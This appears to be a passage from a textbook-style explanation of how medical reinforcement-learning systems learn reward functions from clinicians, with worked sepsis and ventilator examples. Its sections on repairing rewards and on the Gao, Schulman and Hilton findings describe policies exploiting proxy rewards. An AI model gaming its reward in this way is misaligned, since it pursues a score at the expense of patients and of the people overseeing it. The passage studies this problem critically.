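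A policy that succeeds in a trial may later become worse than the alternatives. Once doctors follow it routinely, they stop giving the alternatives, so new records contain less and less evidence about whether those would now work better. To keep checking, a hospital would have to preserve some variation in treatment, perhaps by continuing to randomise between options that its doctors consider equally good.

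## Rewards learned from clinicians

In most of the studies so far, researchers decided what to reward and wrote it as a formula. The alternative is to learn the reward from clinicians, either from the treatments they gave or from their judgements about which patients did better. This is attractive because doctors can often recognise good care without being able to define it.

### Inferring a reward from treatment decisions

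Ordinary reinforcement learning methods search for the optimal policy under a given reward, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* methods search for a reward under which recorded behaviour is optimal, or nearly so. Yu and Huang used such a method to weight the test results in their sepsis rewards.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic version in 2000. If clinicians follow a policy $\pi$ and are acting optimally, the treatment they choose in each state must be at least as good as every alternative:

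$$Q^{\pi}(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

When the policy and the transition probabilities are known, each action value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality that a computer can handle easily. Once it has a reward, an algorithm can look for a policy that achieves the clinicians' goal better than they did, which it could not do by copying their decisions.

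Too many rewards satisfy the inequalities. A reward of zero for everything makes all policies equally good, so whatever the clinicians did counts as optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect if every episode lasts equally long. Ng and Russell avoided these rewards by preferring ones under which the observed choice is better than the alternatives by a wide margin. That is a sensible way to pick one reward, but it provides no evidence about what the clinicians wanted.

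Suppose the clinicians in the two-treatment example always give cautious care. Perhaps they want patients to survive, since cautious care saves 85.7% and aggressive care 75%. Or perhaps the hospital earns money for each day a bed is full, and cautious care keeps patients for 2.86 steps on average instead of 1.25. The records fit both explanations. The two lead to different choices only once the third treatment from the earlier example, which saves 90.9% of patients and takes 1.82 steps, becomes available. Maximising a reward for survival would then mean switching to the new treatment, while maximising a reward for full beds would mean staying with cautious care.

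Real clinicians are not perfectly consistent, so later methods usually assume that they choose better treatments more often, without always choosing the best:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably clinicians choose the better treatment. If they give cautious care to 80% of patients and aggressive care to 20%, then $\beta$ times the difference in value must be $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The records determine only this product, so careless clinicians who see a large difference in value would leave the same records as careful clinicians who see a small one.

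In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits both a competent person pursuing some goal and a perfectly incompetent person pursuing the opposite goal. They also showed that preferring simpler explanations does not reliably pick out the right one. Researchers therefore have to make an assumption about how competent the clinicians are.

Methods that learn rewards from clinicians' decisions usually assume that those decisions are close to optimal. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that clinical practice often violates this assumption, because doctors differ in expertise, hospitals have their own protocols, and patients vary. An algorithm that assumes near-optimal care treats the effects of these differences as goals. For example, if a ward is short of nurses at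 night, its doctors may avoid drugs that need close monitoring. Unless the state includes staffing, the algorithm will infer that the doctors consider those drugs less valuable.

Festor and colleagues found that clinicians often left dangerously low blood pressure largely untreated. Inverse reinforcement learning would treat these cases as evidence that low blood pressure is acceptable, whether the reason was poor care or a decision to stop full treatment.

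### Learning from comparisons

Another approach is to ask people which of two patients' stays went better. This does not require the treating doctors to have acted well, because a comparison between two badly treated patients is still informative. People also do not have to give each stay a numerical score.

The standard model comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total rewards of stays A and B, the probability that someone prefers A is

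$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Learning means adjusting the rewards until these probabilities match people's answers as closely as possible.

For example, suppose that eight out of ten clinicians prefer stay A to stay B, and seven out of ten prefer B to C. This implies that A's total reward exceeds B's by $\ln(8/2) = 1.39$, and B's exceeds C's by $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$. A's total should then exceed C's by 2.23, and about 90% of clinicians should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of totals can fit all three results exactly. In practice, a neural network assigns a reward to each step and adds these up over the stay, so it can also score patients whom nobody has compared.

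The differences in reward measure how predictable people's answers are rather than how much the outcome matters. If every clinician prefers a stay with one fewer blood test to an otherwise identical one, the best-fitting difference is infinite unless the fitting method penalises large rewards. If clinicians split six to four on whether survival with severe brain damage is better than death, the difference is only 0.41, so the blood test would count for more than that choice.

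Pooling clinicians' answers can also produce a reward that matches none of their preferences. Suppose one clinician ranks three stays A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The reward function that best fits these answers gives all three stays the same total reward, although none of the clinicians thinks they are equally good. In a more ordinary disagreement, where 70% of patients would accept severe disability to stay alive and 30% would not, a policy that maximises a pooled reward may give everyone the treatment that suits the majority.

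One solution is to learn a separate reward for each clinician. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that updates its estimate of each clinician's preferences after every cycle of recommendations, while keeping the same safety limits for everyone. Clinicians may find such advice easier to accept, but two similar patients could receive different recommendations because different doctors are on duty, without either patient's preferences being considered. Learning a separate reward for each hospital has a similar drawback. Differences between the rewards could reflect what local patients want, but they could also reflect a local shortage that is misread as a local value.

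### A sepsis reward from discharge summaries

Comparisons take up a lot of clinicians' time, so Tan and colleagues looked for judgements that doctors had already written down. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary describing the illness, the treatment and the patient's condition. The study used the summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays for sepsis at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC databases. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5:

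| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline that better treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survived with a very poor outcome, such as new dependence on a ventilator |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The language model also rated from 0 to 1 how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. Tan and colleagues then paired stays with different scores and trained a neural network to give the higher-scoring stay the higher total reward. They modified the Bradley–Terry method to give more weight to pairs with a larger gap in scores and more informative summaries. The network also had to put a wider margin between the total rewards of stays scored 5 and 1 than between those of stays scored 5 and 4. The resulting reward depends on 48 measurements and the doses of fluid and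 vasopressor, so the policy does not need a discharge summary during treatment.

Three clinicians checked 150 of the summaries. They agreed with the language model almost as much as with each other (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model applied the five categories much as a doctor would. The check did not test the categories themselves, because the clinicians used the same ones.

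The learned reward tracked some aspects of recovery better than hand-written rewards did. The correlations below compare the total reward of each recorded stay with the patient's outcome. *Organ-support-free days* are days in the first week on which the patient was alive and needed no vasopressor, ventilator or dialysis. The discharge score is a rough measure of how well the patient could function on leaving.

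| Reward | Organ-support-free days | Time for shock to resolve | Death in hospital | Discharge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| Vital-sign score and survival | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | 0.41 |

When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and repeated the training, the correlations almost vanished, so the learning method alone had not produced them. But some of the agreement is unsurprising, because the language model's input included the length of each stay and often where the patient went afterwards, and its instructions treated going home as a sign of good recovery.

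Next, they trained a policy on each reward with the same offline algorithm. To compare the policies, they measured how far each patient's recorded treatment was from each policy's recommendations, rather than using off-policy evaluation, whose estimates would not have been comparable across different rewards. If a doctor chose fluid level 4 and vasopressor level 5 where the policy recommended level 1 of both, the distance at that review was $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. They averaged the distances over each patient's stay and related these averages to outcomes, adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity.

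For the policy based on summaries, one standard deviation of extra distance was associated with 0.84 fewer organ-support-free days and slower recovery from shock (a coefficient of 7.79, apparently in hours). These associations were the strongest of any policy compared, but the association with death in hospital was no stronger than for the others. The same extra distance was associated with about 62% higher odds of death, compared with about 65% for the policies trained on survival alone or on SOFA and lactate. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

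Two of the recovery outcomes depend on the treatment itself, so the results are less impressive than they look. A day on a vasopressor does not count as organ-support-free, and shock counts as resolved only once the patient no longer needs the drug. The policy often recommends low doses, so a patient who deteriorates on the second day and needs a high dose will receive far more than it recommends and have fewer organ-support-free days, even if a lower dose would have been fatal. The analysis adjusted for the patient's initial condition but not for later deterioration. Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations and call for silent trials before anyone uses the policy.

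The reward used in training may also rank some stays differently from the comparisons it was learned from. To keep training stable, the study passed each step's reward through tanh, which flattens large values and which Yu and Huang also used. Tanh keeps the rewards for individual steps in the same order, but it can change the order of the totals for whole stays. For example, a stay with step rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than one with 1 and 1, but after tanh (with a scale of 1) the totals are 0.995 and 1.52. The policy is trained on the flattened rewards, which rank the second stay higher.

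### VentPilot and ventilator-free days

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, in the *Journal of Intensive Care*. It learns from recorded treatment and incorporates the preferences of intensive care doctors. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, sets out the main results in a Nonalgorithmic commentary, *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). Lee and colleagues developed the system with data from 3,002 of the study's 4,296 adults and tested it with the other 1,294, of whom 283 were at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

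Patients whose treatment was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Both comparisons were retrospective and used weights to make the groups more alike. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians, but that separate result is in units of the study's reward, not days.

A difference of five days would matter a great deal to patients if VentPilot had caused it. But nobody treated these patients on VentPilot's advice, and doctors may simply have found it easier to follow the recommended pattern in patients who were going to recover anyway. Suppose that half the patients are easy to treat and average 20 ventilator-free days, while the other half are difficult and average 8, whatever settings their doctors choose. If treatment resembles the advice for 70% of the easy patients and 30% of the difficult ones,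 the averages are

$$0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 8 = 16.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 8 = 11.6.$$

Patients whose treatment resembled the advice would have 4.8 more ventilator-free days, even though the settings made no difference. Weighting removes this error if the records show which patients were difficult. But Nonalgorithmic points out that a doctor may have chosen a setting because of a change that the data barely captured.

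Recovery can also cause doctors to agree with the policy. Once a patient improves, most doctors reduce the ventilator's support, and a reasonable policy recommends the same. Patients who improve early spend more of their stay in this easy phase, so their treatment matches the policy more on average. A randomised trial avoids both problems because it assigns the advice at random, before anyone knows how the patient will respond.

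Other studies report the same kind of comparison. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which used reinforcement learning to recommend herbal prescriptions for a bowel disease, acknowledges that treatment matching its policy may be a sign of better care in general. New data have the same problem if nobody acts on the advice. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, the protocol for a prospective study in several countries, uses as its main outcome the proportion of time that clinicians' ventilator settings fall within the system's recommended ranges. This will show whether the advice resembles current practice, but a system that had copied clinicians' mistakes would also score well, as would one with very wide ranges.

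### Repairing a hand-written reward

Learning a whole reward from comparisons can take a great many of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that somebody has already written and learn only a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The correction $g$ starts at zero, so the method first trains a policy on the proxy. It then collects examples of what this policy does and what a *reference policy*, such as current practice, does. Someone compares pairs of examples, one from each policy, and a neural network learns a correction that fits the answers. The method trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats these steps several times. If the policy has found a way to exploit the reward, the comparisons are likely to expose it, because one example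 in each pair comes from that policy.

Suppose a proxy reward gives +1 for recovery, −1 for death and +0.5 for each rise in blood pressure. One patient has five rises and then dies, for a total of 1.5. Another has none and recovers, for a total of 1. A clinician prefers the second outcome, so the proxy ranks the pair wrongly. A correction could raise the second patient's total or lower the first's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the total of the rejected outcome, because most known cases of reward hacking involve too much reward for something undesirable. Their method also discourages changes where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Both tendencies weaken over time, in case the proxy has some other fault.

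A single comparison does not show whether the reward for rises in blood pressure was too large or the penalty for death was too small. Further comparisons can distinguish these explanations, such as one between two survivors who differ only in how often their blood pressure rose.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on Pan and colleagues' reward-hacking tasks, which include glucose control in the diabetes simulator. On these tasks, it matched or outperformed the alternatives they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to find a good policy. It worked even when the original proxy led to very poor behaviour. Unlike penalties that keep a new policy close to a trusted one, it did not require a reference policy that was already good.

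A program, rather than clinicians or patients, generated the preferences from the true reward, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that the method assumes when it learns. Real people get tired, disagree and misjudge long records of glucose readings. A repair also depends on who gives the feedback. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues took cost as the true objective and Laidlaw and colleagues took health, so feedback based on one could change the reward in the opposite direction from feedback based on the other.

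The method needs examples of what the new policy does, and in medicine these have to come from a simulator. A good simulator exists for type 1 diabetes. For sepsis, a team would have to simulate patients with a model learned from medical records, so clinicians would be judging hospital stays that might never occur in reality.

### Leaving the choice to clinicians

In 2020, Niranjani Prasad, Barbara Engelhardt and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed using clinicians' knowledge to find a set of *admissible* rewards rather than one correct reward. A designer lists the things that might matter, such as stable vital signs and time on the ventilator, without fixing their weights. The method then keeps only the weightings whose policies perform fairly similarly to past practice and can be evaluated with high confidence from existing records.

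In the two-treatment example, a penalty of more than 0.133 for each step in intensive care makes aggressive care optimal. If a hospital's doctors had nearly always given cautious care, its records would contain too little evidence to evaluate aggressive care, so the method would exclude penalties above 0.133. Any smaller penalty would still be allowed, and the team would have to choose among them on other grounds.

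Prasad and colleagues tried the method on artificial problems and on records of patients coming off ventilators, where it narrowed the range of weights a designer could reasonably use. It guards against rewards that lead to strange treatment, but it takes past practice as the standard. At a hospital that had nearly always given aggressive care, the method would rule out rewards that lead to cautious care, even if cautious care would save more patients.

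A policy can also leave part of the decision to the clinician. Shengpu Tang, Aditya Modi, Michael Sjoding and Jenna Wiens (2020) developed *set-valued policies*, which offer every treatment whose estimated value is close to the best. The clinician then chooses among them using information that the reward omits, such as side effects or what the patient wants. In simulations and a retrospective sepsis task, the algorithm found groups of treatments with nearly the same estimated value.

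Deciding how close in value two treatments must be for a team to offer both requires care, because small losses add up. If survival scores 1 and death 0, cautious care has a value of 0.857. Giving aggressive care once and cautious care afterwards has a value of 0.771, exactly 10% less, so a team that accepts a 10% loss would offer both treatments. But a doctor who chose aggressive care at every review would save only 75% of patients, a loss of 12.5%. Tang and colleagues' algorithm calculates values as if clinicians will always make the worst choice on offer, so its estimate would include this cumulative loss. The percentage loss also depends on how the reward scores death. If survival scores +1 and death −1, giving aggressive care once loses 24%, so the team would not offer it.

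Clinicians can also help before a policy reaches this stage. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2021), Christina Ji, Michael Oberst, Sanjat Kanjilal and David Sontag looked for patients for whom a learned sepsis policy recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They used the learned model to simulate each patient's course under the policy and compared it with the patient's hospital record.

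The inspection exposed three faults. The model was biased towards predicting discharge. The policy tended to choose high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients in the data had received them in similar conditions. The model also predicted that some patients would be discharged while still on vasopressors, which any intensive-care doctor would recognise as implausible. None of these faults was in the reward formula, so learning a better reward would not have fixed them. An average value over thousands of patients would probably not have revealed them. However, the results of an inspection depend on which cases the reviewers look at, and a plausible simulated recovery can still be wrong.

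### Whose judgement the reward represents

Learning rewards from clinicians can reduce misspecification. A doctor's summary may mention a slow, difficult recovery that a reward based only on survival would miss, and clinicians' comparisons can reveal a bad weight in a formula before it affects anybody. This is an improvement for a team that would otherwise choose its weights by trial and error.

But a learned reward is still a proxy. In the study by Tan and colleagues, a doctor recorded part of their opinion of the patient's stay in a summary, a language model turned the summary into one of five scores, and a neural network approximated those scores from measurements and doses. Information can be lost or distorted at every stage. An algorithm that maximises the final reward will favour treatments that the network scores highly, including those it scores highly only by mistake. In 2022, Leo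 Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this with language models, using one reward model as the true standard and training others to imitate it. Optimising for an imitation's score improved the true score at first, but beyond a certain point the true score fell while the imitation's score kept rising.

More data and better networks could reduce these errors, but researchers would still have to choose whose judgement to learn. The five categories in the sepsis study rank every survivor above every patient who died. A patient who would rather die than depend permanently on a ventilator would put category 2 above category 3. If researchers reversed those two categories, the language model's classifications might match the clinicians' just as closely as before, but the same algorithm would learn a different reward from the same summaries.
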